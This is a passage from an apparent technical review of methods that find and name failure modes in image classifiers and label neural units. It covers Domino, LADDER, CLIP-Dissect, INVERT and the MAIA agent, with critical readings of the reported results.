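To measure how often such a method succeeds, researchers need classifiers whose failures they already know. Eyuboglu and colleagues made 1,235 of them by altering the training data so that a classifier would do badly on a chosen group. They kept a case only if the gap in accuracy exceeded 10 points. Of these cases, 984 used photographs, 221 chest X-rays and 30 brain recordings.

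| Kind of slice | How the team created the failure | Cases | Right name ranked first | Right name in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | A subclass makes up only 1–10% of its class | 202 | 34.7% | 57.4% |
| Correlated | The label has a correlation of 0.2–0.8 with another attribute | 706 | 41.0% | 55.4% |
| Mislabelled | 1–30% of a subclass has wrong labels | 327 | 39.0% | 48.7% |

Domino's naming results cover only photographs, and a synonym of the slice's name counts as correct. The results are far above chance, since Domino chose from thousands of phrases. Still, its first suggestion was wrong in about three out of five cases, and someone who read all ten suggestions would have to work out which one, if any, was right.

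Eyuboglu and colleagues report that Domino found the target slice in 36% of cases across all three kinds of data, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. They judged a slice by precision-at-10, the share of its ten highest-ranked images that belong to the target. This measure doesn't show how much of the target the method found, because ten correct images are enough for a perfect score. When a method returned several slices, they used the one that best matched the target, but a user with a real classifier wouldn't know which one that was. They left testing whether people can act on the descriptions to later user studies.

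### What the shared space contributes

The team also tested whether the text in CLIP's training helps to find slices. They kept Domino's grouping step but replaced CLIP with BiT (Big Transfer), a network trained on images without text. They ran this comparison on real classifiers and on simulated ones, which made random errors more often inside the target slice.

On photographs with simulated classifiers, CLIP gave an average precision-at-10 of 0.57, about 9 points higher than BiT. With real classifiers, the two performed equally well. Both did nearly 15 points better than the classifier's own internal activations, which earlier methods often used. Much of Domino's advantage over those methods may therefore come from using a good general-purpose image model, whether or not it learned from text.

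The simulated classifiers are a better test in one respect, because a real classifier may have coherent failures besides the one the team created, and a method that finds one of these gets no credit. The lost credit could hide a benefit of CLIP, but it could equally have lowered BiT's score. Text training helped more clearly on data other than photographs. For simulated classifiers of X-rays, the best image-text model scored 0.77 and BiT 0.70. For brain recordings, the model trained with reports scored 0.70 and the one without 0.53, and the advantage held with real classifiers too.

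A second comparison tested the grouping step, with CLIP supplying the vectors. For rare and mislabelled slices of photographs, Domino's mixture model had an average precision-at-10 of 0.64, about twice that of the next-best method. For correlated slices, it did worse than a baseline that ignores the vectors and sorts images by the cells of the confusion matrix. This makes sense for a classifier that relies on drains, because most of the collapsed lungs it misses will be those without a drain, so collecting the misses gives nearly the right slice.

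Correlated slices make up more than half of the photograph cases, and the chest-drain failure that Eyuboglu and colleagues use to motivate Domino is also a correlated slice. A much simpler method can find slices of this kind. In the chest-drain case, however, it would return only misclassified X-rays, and someone would still have to see what they share. The shared image-text space is more clearly useful for naming failures than for finding them, since neither BiT nor a confusion matrix provides any words.

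### Failures that already have names

Eyuboglu and colleagues built their target slices from existing labels: the class hierarchy of ImageNet, the 40 attributes in CelebA and the 14 conditions marked in the X-ray collection. This guarantees that each target is coherent and has a name, because people had already defined it. The evaluation therefore leaves out failures that people have no word for or never thought to record.

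This favours methods that depend on language. CLIP learned from captions, which mostly mention things that people notice and have words for. Its vectors should therefore separate dogs in snow from dogs on grass more reliably than they separate pictures from two slightly different scanners. The 36% and the naming rates come from failures that suit Domino, so they may be too optimistic for failures in general.

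*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) raises the related objection that slicing by recorded attributes misses failures caused by properties of the image signal, because clinical records don't include those properties. Clustering a deep network's vectors may also miss these failures, since training tends to make the network less sensitive to variation that doesn't matter for its task. A slight change in how a machine acquires an image could then affect a classifier without producing a visible cluster.

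### Comparing errors with successes

Later methods skip clustering and compare the images a classifier got wrong with those it got right. Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, do this in CLIP's space, one class at a time. They train a support vector machine (SVM) to find the flat boundary that best separates the vectors of correctly and incorrectly classified images. The direction perpendicular to this boundary points from successes to errors, and images further along it tend to be harder for the classifier. How well the SVM predicts errors on held-out images indicates how consistent the failure is.

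To name the failure, they match captions to this direction instead of to an average of images. Each candidate caption adds detail to a general one, as "a photo of a person with a moustache" does to "a photo of a person". With $c$ and $r$ as the vectors of the specific and the general caption, they compute

$$\hat c=\frac{c-r}{\lVert c-r\rVert}$$

This isolates what the added words contribute. The caption whose $\hat c$ points most strongly towards the errors becomes the description.

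Jain and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs with 20 broad classes of five subclasses each. In each broad class they removed many training images of one subclass, such as beavers among the aquatic mammals. The caption for that subclass ranked first in 80% of the broad classes and in the top two in 95%. These figures look much better than Domino's, but each class had only five candidate captions, so guessing would have put the right one first 20% of the time. They leave better ways of producing candidates to future work and note that the method finds only the most prominent failure in each class.

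On chest X-rays, the same method picked up a failure related to image quality. Among patients without fluid around the lungs, the images that the SVM rated hardest were blurrier and darker than the rest. Jain and colleagues then checked the direction in which the X-rays had passed through each patient. Front-to-back X-rays, which are usually less clear, made up 38% of this class but 60% of the flagged images. CLIP's space can therefore capture at least some failures related to image quality, although the researchers made the connection to X-ray direction themselves.

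### Getting words from captions

Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, object that both Domino and the SVM method match failures to a vocabulary chosen in advance. Their method, Bias-to-Text, uses a captioning model to describe every misclassified image of a class, and an algorithm then extracts keywords from the captions. Because the keywords come from generated text, no one has to list the possible failures beforehand.

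A frequent keyword may simply describe the class, so Bias-to-Text uses CLIP to check whether the word $a$ fits the errors better than the successes:

$$s(a)=\mathrm{sim}(a,D_{\text{wrong}})-\mathrm{sim}(a,D_{\text{correct}})$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is the average cosine similarity between the word and a set of images. Kim and colleagues applied this to Waterbirds, a dataset in which most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, so classifiers learn to rely on the background. For misclassified waterbirds, "bird" scored close to zero, while "bamboo" had one of the highest scores. The dataset labels the background only as "land", so the keyword is more specific.

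Kim and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 between a keyword's score and the classifier's accuracy on images that match the keyword. This is weaker support than it seems, because they used CLIP to decide which images match. Both numbers therefore depend on whether CLIP places the keyword closer to the misclassified images or to the correctly classified ones, and the two would tend to correlate even if CLIP matched the keyword to the wrong images.

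A better test is whether the keywords help repair a classifier. Kim and colleagues used them to sort the Waterbirds training images by background, then retrained the classifier to do well on every group. Its accuracy on the worst group rose from 62.6% to 90.7%, about the same as the 89.9% they got using the dataset's own background labels. However, the best earlier method they list reached 88.5% by inferring the groups without any words, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on naming the failure.

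The keywords can also name things that aren't in the picture. Bias-to-Text returned "cave" for photographs of wardrobes from low-income countries, because the wardrobes often stood in dark places that resemble caves. It returned "window" for pictures with artificial frost, apparently because they look like views through a frozen pane. A researcher can use both words to find images that the classifier tends to get wrong, but neither word describes the cause, and someone who read only "cave" would misunderstand the failure.

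The choice of captioning model also affects the details. All five models that Kim and colleagues tried led to "forest" for waterbirds and "beach" for landbirds, but only one led to "rainforest" and "lake". Agreement on the broad cause suggests that the bias is real, but a finer description is less certain when it appears with only one captioner.

### Attributes proposed by a language model

*LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) adds a language model to suggest what the errors might have in common. It trains a projection from the classifier's internal representation of each image into the space of an image-text model. For each class, it then subtracts the average of the misclassified images from the average of the correctly classified ones. The difference points towards whatever the correctly classified images have and the misclassified ones lack, which suits a failure like the missing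 chest drain. Domino makes the reverse comparison, so a missing object gets a negative score.

LADDER then searches a large collection of text for the sentences that best match this difference. For chest X-rays, it takes 100 sentences from radiology reports. Several of those retrieved for collapsed lungs mention chest tubes, another name for drains. GPT-4o, a language model, reads the sentences without seeing any images and proposes attributes that the classifier may depend on. It also writes several sentences for testing each attribute. LADDER averages the vectors of these sentences, selects the images least similar to the average, and checks whether the classifier's error rate is at least 10% higher on them than on the class as a whole.

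LADDER generates the names from retrieved sentences and can reject an attribute if the classifier doesn't make more errors when it is absent. For detecting collapsed lungs, it proposed chest tubes as an attribute. Ghosh and colleagues report that the classifier was right for about 98% of patients with chest tubes and 31% without them.

The name is correct, but the size of the gap is doubtful. LADDER uses the classifier's own representation, projected into the shared space, to identify which images show a tube. If the classifier misses a collapsed lung, its representation may also be a poor match for sentences about treating one, whether or not a tube is visible. The group "without tubes" would then include errors of every kind. Elsewhere in the paper, Ghosh and colleagues report that an ordinarily trained classifier is 60.3% accurate on patients without tubes, which is still poor but nearly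 double 31%.

Their main comparisons use datasets with known biases. On the medical datasets, they report a 50% improvement in precision-at-10 over Domino and another clustering method. The chest-tube problem had been in the literature for years, so GPT-4o may have identified it from its training, although the retrieved sentences would also have been a strong hint. Recovering a known failure shows that the steps work together, but it is easier than finding a new one.

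LADDER also depends on suitable text. When Ghosh and colleagues replaced the radiology reports with descriptions written by medical image-text models, LADDER did worse on chest X-rays. On everyday photographs, generated descriptions worked about as well as captions. In another experiment, they gave the language model patients' records and technical information about the image files instead of reports. It proposed age as a factor for a classifier of mammograms, and accuracy differed by 19.5 percentage points between patients aged 70 or over and the rest. This check used recorded ages, so it didn't rely on an image-text model to group the patients.

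### Predicting the failures of CLIP itself

All these methods rely on CLIP or a similar model, which makes mistakes of its own. In *FailSAE*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) try to predict when CLIP or SigLIP will misclassify an image. They train a sparse autoencoder with 49,152 features on a late layer of the image encoder. For each image, they pass the 300 most active features to a small network that predicts whether the classification is correct. They then continue training the autoencoder and the small network together to make the features more useful for spotting errors.

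FailSAE's AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen error as riskier than a randomly chosen correct prediction, was 85.6% on CIFAR-100, 93.9% on the simpler CIFAR-10 and 81.4% on ImageNet. Guessing gives 50%. A method that predicts failures from concepts defined by people reached at most 60.5% on ImageNet. Such lists of concepts may leave out much of what matters, but part of the difference may also come from FailSAE's training. The other method uses fixed rules, whereas FailSAE learned from examples of errors, including pictures that the team had deliberately corrupted or attacked, and the test images had similar alterations.

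FailSAE shows the ten images that activate each feature most, without a description in words, so a person has to interpret them. Ma and colleagues inspected the 5% of features with the highest average activation and found that for 25.5% of these features, the images shared a concept tied to a class, such as acoustic guitars or pool tables. Before the extra training on errors, 18.6% did. The other features may still respond to something consistent, such as a style, but no class name obviously fits their images.

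These less specific features become more prominent when CLIP fails. Ma and colleagues classed 297 of the 1,000 features most often active on correctly classified images as ambiguous or style-related, compared with 414 of the 1,000 most often active on ordinary misclassified images. This could be a problem for methods that use CLIP to name failures, if the features that accompany its errors are also the hardest to put into words. But Ma and colleagues count a feature as ambiguous when its exemplars come from many different classes, and such a feature can still be easy to name, as one for grass would be.

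## The case for fixed concept lists

Some researchers think the early labelling methods fell short mostly for reasons other than their use of a fixed list. Network Dissection had only about 1,200 labels, gave each unit only one, and used only the unit's strongest activations. Now that image-text models can recognise what a picture shows, a list can be much longer, and a method can combine several entries to describe one unit.

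Unlike generated text, a list also gives every candidate a score on every picture, so a researcher can see how close the runner-up came. Anyone who repeats the procedure with the same list, pictures and models should get the same answer, whereas a language model may word its answer differently each time. Lists also allow negative findings. Scoring "face" for every unit, for example, would catch face-selective units that the MILAN team could miss by searching descriptions for the word. Similarly, engineers who test a pedestrian detector on people in dark clothing can report that they checked this condition and found no weakness, which they couldn't conclude just because a captioner never mentioned dark clothing.

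### CLIP-Dissect

CLIP-Dissect, by Oikarinen and Weng, labels a network's units using a set of unlabelled pictures and a list of phrases. CLIP first encodes every picture and phrase, and the inner product of each picture-phrase pair goes into a table with one row per picture and one column per phrase. The network then processes the same pictures, and the method records a unit's average activation on each. Finally, a matching function compares these activations with each column of the table, and the best-matching phrase becomes the unit's label. Oikarinen and Weng call the list a "predefined concept set" in an appendix, although their abstract uses the word "open-ended".

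The choice of matching function makes a large difference. Oikarinen and Weng compared several on the last layer of an ImageNet classifier, with the 1,000 class names as the list. Plain cosine similarity found the right name for 15.9% of the units, probably because it gives too much weight to the many pictures that hardly activate the unit. The function they settled on, SoftWPMI, found it for 95.0%. It scores a phrase $t$ as

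$$\sum_i \log\big(1+m_i\,(p(t\mid x_i)-1)\big)-\log p(t)$$

Here $p(t\mid x_i)$ is the probability CLIP assigns to the phrase for picture $x_i$ when choosing from the list. The weight $m_i$ is the assumed probability that the picture is a true example of what the unit responds to. It falls from 0.998 for the most activating picture to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is 0 for all the others, so they have no effect. The last term subtracts the phrase's popularity across the layer's units, much as MILAN's formula does.

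If CLIP is certain that a picture doesn't show the phrase, the expression inside the logarithm is 0.002 for the top picture and 0.03 for the hundredth. If $m_i$ were 1, the expression would be 0, and a single odd picture would rule out a phrase that suits the other 99.

CLIP-Dissect labelled every neuron in five layers of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, in 3 minutes and 50 seconds. On the same hardware, MILAN needed about 55 minutes and Network Dissection more than four hours. CLIP encodes the pictures and phrases only once, however many neurons there are, so a researcher who doubts a label can edit the list of phrases and run the method again.

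### How much the list matters

One of Oikarinen and Weng's experiments separates the effect of the concept list from the effect of how a method matches concepts to units. They tested Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect on 267 output units of a scene classifier, each with a class name that appears in Broden, and gave both methods Broden's pictures and labels. Network Dissection chose exactly the right name for 44% of the units and CLIP-Dissect for 58%, although only Network Dissection could use the hand-drawn outlines. Better matching therefore raised accuracy by 14 percentage points with the same list.

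They also varied the list while labelling the output units of an ImageNet classifier, and measured how close each label was in meaning to the unit's class name, with 1 as a perfect match. Labels averaged 0.42 whether they came from Broden or from a list of 3,000 common English words. The average rose to 0.47 with 10,000 words, 0.53 with 20,000, and 0.97 with only the 1,000 class names. Having the right entries on the list helps far more than making it longer, but in a hidden layer nobody knows in advance which entries are right.

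Scoring every phrase on every picture can also identify a unit's concept when none of the pictures show it, which surprised Oikarinen and Weng. They ran the method with pictures from CIFAR-100, which include no dogs or birds. It still named the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog units and the correct species for 22 of 59 bird units. One of these units detects the little blue heron, but its exemplars were pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs, so a captioner would probably have described the dolphins.

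Some mistakes remain even when the right word is on the list. CLIP-Dissect labelled one early unit "zebra" although the unit probably detects stripes. The list included "stripes", since the method used it for another unit. Another unit got "underwater" where "blue" would have been closer. CLIP-Dissect averages a unit's activation over the whole picture, which loses the information about which part activated the unit.

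### INVERT: labels joined by logic

Some units respond to a combination of things, and a longer list of single words doesn't help describe them. Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023) describe such units in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* by joining labels with AND, OR and NOT. Their method, INVERT, needs pictures that people have already labelled, but not outlines of the objects in them. It also doesn't use CLIP, and they argue that using a model to write the descriptions would add another model that needs explaining.

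INVERT scores a label by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen picture with the concept activates the unit more than a randomly chosen picture without it:

$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac{\text{pairs in which the picture with the concept activates the unit more}}{\text{all pairs of one picture with the concept and one without}}$$

A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. For INVERT, Bykov and colleagues used 50,000 ImageNet pictures with 1,000 class names and added 473 broader categories, such as "truck". The method starts with the best single labels, adds another label to each, keeps the best results and repeats until the formulas reach a set length. The 1,473 labels give over a million pairs joined by AND, so the search skips most formulas and may miss the best one. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) is about guaranteeing that the search finds the best formula.

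Combining labels into formulas weakens the argument that no list can hold every phrase, because the list only has to hold the parts. The grass unit from the MILAN paper could be labeled "grass AND animal", which is closer than "grass" but also fits a picture of an animal on a road far from the grass. Some descriptions, such as "two of the same object next to each other", can't be expressed by combining labels this way.

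The highest-scoring formula isn't always the most useful one. For one unit in a classifier, Bykov and colleagues required the label to cover a larger and larger share of the pictures:

| Label | AUC | Share of pictures it covers |
|---|---|---|
| recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck | 0.96 | 0.3% |
| recreational vehicle OR truck AND NOT pickup | 0.92 | 0.7% |
| public transport OR motor vehicle AND NOT car | 0.82 | 1.6% |

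The narrowest label scores best, but it leaves out most of the vehicles the unit may respond to. INVERT's results are repeatable only if researchers agree on the minimum share, because different minimum shares will produce different labels for the same unit.

INVERT also tests whether the link between a label and a unit could be chance. For one unit, a deliberately poor label failed with a p-value of 0.35, while INVERT's own labels passed with values below 0.005. Passing is weaker evidence when the method has tried many labels. If each of the 1,473 labels is tested separately at the usual 5% threshold, about 74 will pass for a unit that responds to none of them.

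### Linear Explanations: labels with weights

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, criticise methods that look only at a unit's exemplars, including their own CLIP-Dissect. They switched off each unit of ResNet-50 in turn and measured how much the network's predictions changed on 50,000 pictures. On average, the 15 pictures that activated a unit most accounted for 0.26% of its total effect, the top 100 for 1.5%, and the top tenth of pictures for 31%. A single exemplar contributes more to that effect than an average picture, but there are so few exemplars that most of the effect comes from other pictures.

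A linear explanation covers the whole range of activations with a weighted sum of concepts. It predicts the unit's activation on picture $x$ as

$$s(x)=w_1\,P(c_1\mid x)+w_2\,P(c_2\mid x)+\dots$$

where $P(c\mid x)$ is the probability, estimated by SigLIP, that the picture shows concept $c$. Take the explanation 3 × dog + 2 × cat. It predicts an activation of 3 for a picture that certainly shows only a dog, 2 for only a cat, 5 for both and 0 for neither. If SigLIP is 90% sure of a dog and 20% sure of a cat, the prediction is 2.7 + 0.4 = 3.1. The logical label "dog OR cat" would treat the dog, the cat and the pair alike.

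The method finds the weights by minimising the squared difference between predicted and actual activations on 70% of the pictures. A penalty on large weights pushes most of them to zero. The method then builds a short explanation from the remaining concepts, adding one at a time as long as each raises the correlation on other pictures by more than 0.02, up to ten concepts. For the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, the explanations averaged 4.7 concepts.

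One unit in that layer responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dogs. Linear Explanations captured both responses, while the single-label methods named only things connected with the strongest activations. Linear Explanations also accurately described a unit in another network that responds to military ships, military aircraft and bald eagles. A writer looking for one phrase to cover all three might have chosen something vague, or an American theme that the unit doesn't detect.

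On images not used for fitting, predictions from CLIP-Dissect's labels had an average correlation of 0.19 with the activations of ResNet-50's units, compared with 0.38 for predictions from linear explanations. Changing the concept list made a much smaller difference. The correlation was 0.34 with the 1,000 ImageNet class names, 0.36 with 20,000 common words, and 0.38 with a selected list of 8,438 entries that combined class names, Broden's labels and common nouns. This supports the view that the form of the early labels reduced their accuracy more than the size of the list did.

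Part of the gain comes from the test, because a second SigLIP model turned the explanations into predictions and probably represented words in the same way as the first. When CLIP made the predictions, linear explanations scored 0.30 and CLIP-Dissect 0.17. A harder test replaces the unit's activations with the predicted ones and checks whether the network's output stays the same. Linear explanations scored 0.07 on this test, where a perfect explanation scores 1 and replacing the activations with their average scores 0. Oikarinen and Weng suspect that many neurons have no short explanation.

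Weighted sums are limited too, because they cannot express that two concepts must both be present. That requires a condition like INVERT's AND. For the grass unit, 1 × grass + 1 × animal predicts a moderate activation for an empty lawn, but the unit is inactive on such an image.

### Searching for failures along listed attributes

A list for describing failures can consist of the conditions in which a system has to work. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, start from a description of these conditions, called the system's operational design domain. If a car must detect pedestrians of any age in any clothing, age and clothing colour go on the list. Developers who learn that a detector fails under one of these conditions know which pictures to collect for retraining.

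CLIP tags each picture with one value for every attribute, such as "hat" or "no hat". The method then calculates the error rate for every slice, meaning all the pictures that share a value or a pair of values, and ranks the slices by a score that favours large ones with many errors. Nine yes-or-no attributes give 18 single-value slices and 144 pairs, few enough to check them all. In a test on artificial data with nine such attributes, about 30 of the 162 slices counted as weak. The search found no marked weakness in the other 130 or so, which is also a finding because it checked every one.

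These negative findings depend on accurate tags. An earlier paper from the same group, *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals* (2023), warns that CLIP is itself a black box, which makes it harder to use for validating another network. The group had previously avoided this problem by using a driving simulator that records each pedestrian's attributes. With real photographs, wrong tags mix pictures without hats into the "hat" slice and pull its error rate towards the average, so a harmful condition can look harmless.

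Gannamaneni and colleagues correct for this. Let $a$ be the share of pictures tagged "hat" that really show one, and $b$ the share tagged "no hat" that really don't. If $e_1$ and $e_0$ are the error rates in the two tagged groups, the estimated error rate for pictures with hats is

$$\hat e=\frac{b\,e_1-(1-a)\,e_0}{a+b-1}$$

Suppose that 60% of the "hat" tags and 98% of the "no hat" tags are right (call these shares $a$ and $b$), and that the model's error rates on the two tagged groups are 33% and 3%. Correcting for the wrong tags raises the estimated error rate on pictures with hats from 33% to 54%. People checked 60 pictures for each tag to estimate $a$ and $b$ for street and railway photographs. If $a+b$ is close to 1, the tags carry almost no information about the attribute, and the method discards it.

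The formula assumes that the classifier errs equally often whether or not CLIP has tagged the picture correctly. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this isn't always true. For example, a half-hidden person may confuse both models.

They tested the method on the 202,599 portraits in CelebA, which come with human-made labels. A classifier trained on a large version of ImageNet recognised a person in 94.4% of them. The seven worst slices the method found all involved hats, probably because the classifier took the hat for the main object and answered "artifact". For women in hats, the error rate was 38% according to CLIP's tags, 61% after correction and 69% according to the human labels. The correction can also overshoot. For beardless people in hats, it gave an error rate of 69%, compared with 51% according to the human labels. The seven slices still included the six worst according to the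 human labels. Without the correction, the top slice was pale-skinned people in hats. CLIP recognises pale skin poorly, and the corrected version discarded that attribute.

On the same portraits, Domino's top slice contained 64% of all the people the classifier missed, with descriptions such as "a photo of the vocalist person" and "a band photo of a person". Gannamaneni and colleagues consider these too generic to act on. The SVM method by Jain and colleagues did identify the main problem, "a photo of a person wearing a hat", but not its combinations with other attributes. The comparison favours the listed attributes, since the reference slices use the same nine. Domino may also have found a separate weakness that none of the nine attributes could reveal. ImageNet sometimes labels a photo of a person holding an object as the object, so performers with instruments or microphones could well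 be hard for this classifier to detect.

### Pedestrians on streets and railways

Gannamaneni and colleagues also examined three models that locate pedestrians in street and railway scenes. They cropped each pedestrian from the image before tagging and left out the smallest ones, which neither CLIP nor people could tag reliably.

| Dataset | Average error rate | Worst slice | Corrected error rate |
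|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100k (streets) | 5.7% | not blurry, partly hidden | 22.1% |
| Cityscapes (streets) | 1.5% | adults with dark skin | 10.5% |
| RailSem19 (railways) | 64% | young people with dark skin | 100% |

A safety engineer could use these results, but the numbers are less certain than they look. All five of the worst slices in BDD100k include "not blurry", which is odd, because sharp pictures should be easier. CLIP's "not blurry" tags were right only 48% of the time and its "blurry" tags 71%, so $a+b-1$ is 0.19. The correction therefore multiplies any difference between the two groups by about five, along with any error from checking only 60 pictures. The worst slice's other condition, that the pedestrian is partly hidden, is more reliable because BDD100k records it.

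The worst slice in RailSem19 has a reported gap of 46 points to the average. Adding that to the average of 64% gives 110%, so the correction must have produced an impossible value that the team then capped at 100%. In Cityscapes, all five of the worst slices include dark skin, but only 55% of CLIP's "dark skin" tags were right. A weakness on pedestrians with dark skin would be serious, and hand-labelled pictures of the same pedestrians could confirm it.

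### When the right concept is missing

The main objection to any list is that when a concept is missing, the nearest entry replaces it and looks just as definite as a correct label, as with the grass unit. In an example from Bykov and colleagues, INVERT labelled one unit of an ImageNet classifier "African chameleon". Earlier research had found that such classifiers respond to Chinese watermarks, so the team added 50 pictures with Chinese watermarks and 50 with Latin ones. The label changed to "Chinese text" and the AUC rose to 0.99. This unit has one of the three strongest connections to the class "carton". Anyone who trusted the first label would have been puzzled by that connection and might not have discovered that the classifier relies on watermarks.

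Defenders of lists can reply that when the right concept is missing, even the best match will score low, so a cut-off can catch such labels. Oikarinen and Weng tested this for CLIP-Dissect by having two people rate whether the labels of 500 neurons matched their exemplars, with 1 for yes, 0.5 for maybe and 0 for no. The average rating was 0.66. Labels scoring above the chosen cut-off had an average rating of 0.75, compared with 0.53 for those below it. A low score suggests that a label may be wrong, but many labels below the cut-off still seemed acceptable and some above it did not.

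A wrong label can also score well. Suppose "African chameleon" had an AUC of 0.95. Only 50 of the 50,000 pictures show chameleons, so about 2,500 other pictures (5%) would still activate the unit more than an average chameleon picture does. Hundreds of pictures with watermarks could rank above almost every chameleon without lowering the score much. Looking at the exemplars would expose the mistake in this case, but the score alone would not.

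Even when a low score signals a problem, it doesn't identify the cause. The unit may respond to something outside the list, to several unrelated things, or to nothing that people can name. CLIP-Dissect labelled one early unit "music", and human annotators couldn't find a clear concept for it either. Bykov and colleagues could correct the chameleon label only because they already suspected watermarks. A language model could propose concepts to test, as it does in LINE. To test a new concept with CLIP-Dissect, a user adds one line to a text file.

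## The case for descriptions tested by experiment

Bykov and colleagues tested their suspicion about watermarks by adding new pictures. Several newer methods make such a test a routine part of describing a network. Their developers care less about whether a description comes from a list, a captioner or a guess than about whether it predicts the network's response to new images. They treat it as a hypothesis that no one should believe until it has passed this test. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites recent arguments that, more generally, claims about the inner workings of neural networks should be falsifiable and reproducible.

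Describe-and-Dissect and LINE use generated images only to rank their candidate labels, so if every candidate is poor, they return a poor label. LINE's object-removal test came only after the search ended. A full test needs a way to reject a description and look for another.

### How MAIA works

In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) had a language model do the testing. Several of them had worked on MILAN, and they now consider methods of that kind useful mainly for producing hypotheses. Their system, MAIA, is an agent, meaning the language model chooses each step itself. The model is GPT-4V, a 2023 version of GPT-4 that accepts images as well as text.

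MAIA receives a written task, such as describing one unit, and a manual for a small library of Python functions. It writes short programs that call these functions and receives the resulting pictures and activations. One function fetches the 15 ImageNet pictures that activate the unit most, with the active regions highlighted. Others generate a picture from a text prompt, using Stable Diffusion, or edit a picture according to a written instruction. Another uses a fresh copy of GPT-4V, with no information about the earlier experiments, to describe what some pictures show. The last function logs the results.

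The instructions tell MAIA to summarise what the activating pictures have in common, list several hypotheses and test all of them, revising the list after each experiment until it has proved or disproved every entry. It then writes a description and a short label, joining the parts with "OR" if the unit responds to several things.

*MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, from MIT CSAIL, describes one run of MAIA. The unit's exemplars were pictures of people in formal clothes, with close-ups of their chins and necks. MAIA listed facial expressions, chins and neckties as possible causes. A captioner would have had to guess, because the exemplars contain all three. MAIA generated and edited pictures to test each one separately, and when it added a bow tie to a picture of a face, the activation rose. The face already had a chin and an expression, so neither explains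 the rise. Other explanations remain possible, since an editing model that adds a bow tie may well add a collar too. In another example from the MAIA team, the system generated pictures of a pet and a child wearing bow ties to check whether the response depended on the wearer.

### Neurons with known answers

Nobody knows the correct description of a real neuron, so the team built 85 synthetic ones. Each combines a model that finds whatever a text names in an image with another that outlines it. A synthetic neuron for stripes returns the outlined stripes, and its activation is the first model's confidence that it found them. About half of the 85 respond to a single concept. Others respond to either of two concepts, such as a dog or a car, and the rest respond to one concept only when another is present. One of these responds to grass only when a dog is also in the picture, much like the grass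 neuron in the MILAN paper.

Eight interpretability researchers labelled a quarter of these neurons with the same tools and instructions as MAIA. Crowd workers then saw the correct answer next to two descriptions and chose the closer one. They preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's in 73% of comparisons, and to the researchers' in 53%. The second figure comes from about 210 judgements, with ten workers judging each of about 21 neurons. The paper gives a margin of error of 0.1 percentage points, but a sample of that size has a margin of about 7, so MAIA and the researchers could easily be tied. The workers preferred the researchers' descriptions to MILAN's in 83% of comparisons, compared with 73% for MAIA's.

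The synthetic neurons are easier to describe than many real ones because the team used only concepts that the two models could outline reliably. This excludes neurons that detect edges, or the radial pattern that flower petals share with bicycle wheels.

### MAIA against human experts on real units

The team also ran MAIA on 100 units from each of three trained networks, and the eight researchers again labelled a quarter of them. They usually needed about seven rounds of experiments per unit, but one difficult unit took 39.

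The team compared the descriptions in two tests. In the first test, GPT-4 wrote prompts for pictures that fit each description and for unrelated pictures. A second copy of GPT-4 then picked the seven prompts that best fitted each description and the seven that fitted it worst. An image generator drew the pictures, and the team measured how strongly they activated the unit. In the second test, people read a description and chose which of four sets of real photographs activated the unit strongly, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

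| Network | Measure | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | MAIA | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | Activation on matching pictures | 2.99 | 3.37 | 3.50 | 4.15 |
| DINO | Activation on matching pictures | 1.03 | 0.44 | 1.93 | 1.97 |
| CLIP | Activation on matching pictures | 2.79 | 3.36 | 3.41 | 3.29 |
| ResNet-152 | People's correct choices | 66% | – | 79% | 85% |
| DINO | People's correct choices | 48% | – | 67% | 81% |
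| CLIP | People's correct choices | 57% | – | 65% | 70% |

Rott Shaham and colleagues conclude that MAIA is often on a par with experts. This is true for two of the three networks by the first measure, but by the second, the experts' descriptions were more useful on all three, by 4 to 14 points. Where the two measures conflict, I would give the second more weight because it involves neither GPT-4 nor generated pictures. However, its wrong answers were random photographs, which a fairly vague description could rule out.

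CLIP-Dissect does surprisingly well here for a method that picks a phrase from a list and runs no experiments. On ResNet-152 and CLIP, pictures matching its labels activated the units almost as much as pictures matching MAIA's labels, with average activations within 0.13 of each other. Pictures that didn't match its labels activated the units less than those that didn't match MAIA's, so the gap between matching and non-matching pictures was slightly wider for CLIP-Dissect. Adjusting for each unit's typical range of activation made the gap slightly wider for MAIA instead. MAIA clearly outperformed CLIP-Dissect only on DINO.

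### Do the experiments improve the result?

A test on a dog classifier gives better evidence for experiments. The team trained the classifier on generated pictures of four breeds, each shown mostly against one background, and it got 73.1% right when the backgrounds were switched. They then took 50 informative neurons from its last layer and asked MAIA which ones responded to a single breed whatever the background. MAIA selected 22. A new classifier that used only those neurons got 83.7% right, without any training pictures in which breed and background were unrelated.

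GPT-4V also labelled the same 50 neurons from their exemplars alone, and the team kept those with labels about dogs, but this gave only 69.0%, worse than the original classifier. MAIA used the same language model, so its experiments probably made the difference, although the tasks weren't identical. MAIA had been given the four breeds and the possible backgrounds, with instructions to look for neurons that depended on the background. The setting also suited MAIA because its test pictures probably resembled the training data more than they usually would. Stable Diffusion 1.4 had made the dog pictures, and MAIA made its test pictures with version 1.5.

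### Where MAIA goes wrong

Some errors come from the tools. The editing model sometimes leaves an object in place, removes the wrong one or changes half the picture. Stable Diffusion has trouble with negatives, such as "a flagpole without a flag". The team therefore prompted MAIA to request replacements, such as a plain shirt instead of a bow tie, but this didn't always work.

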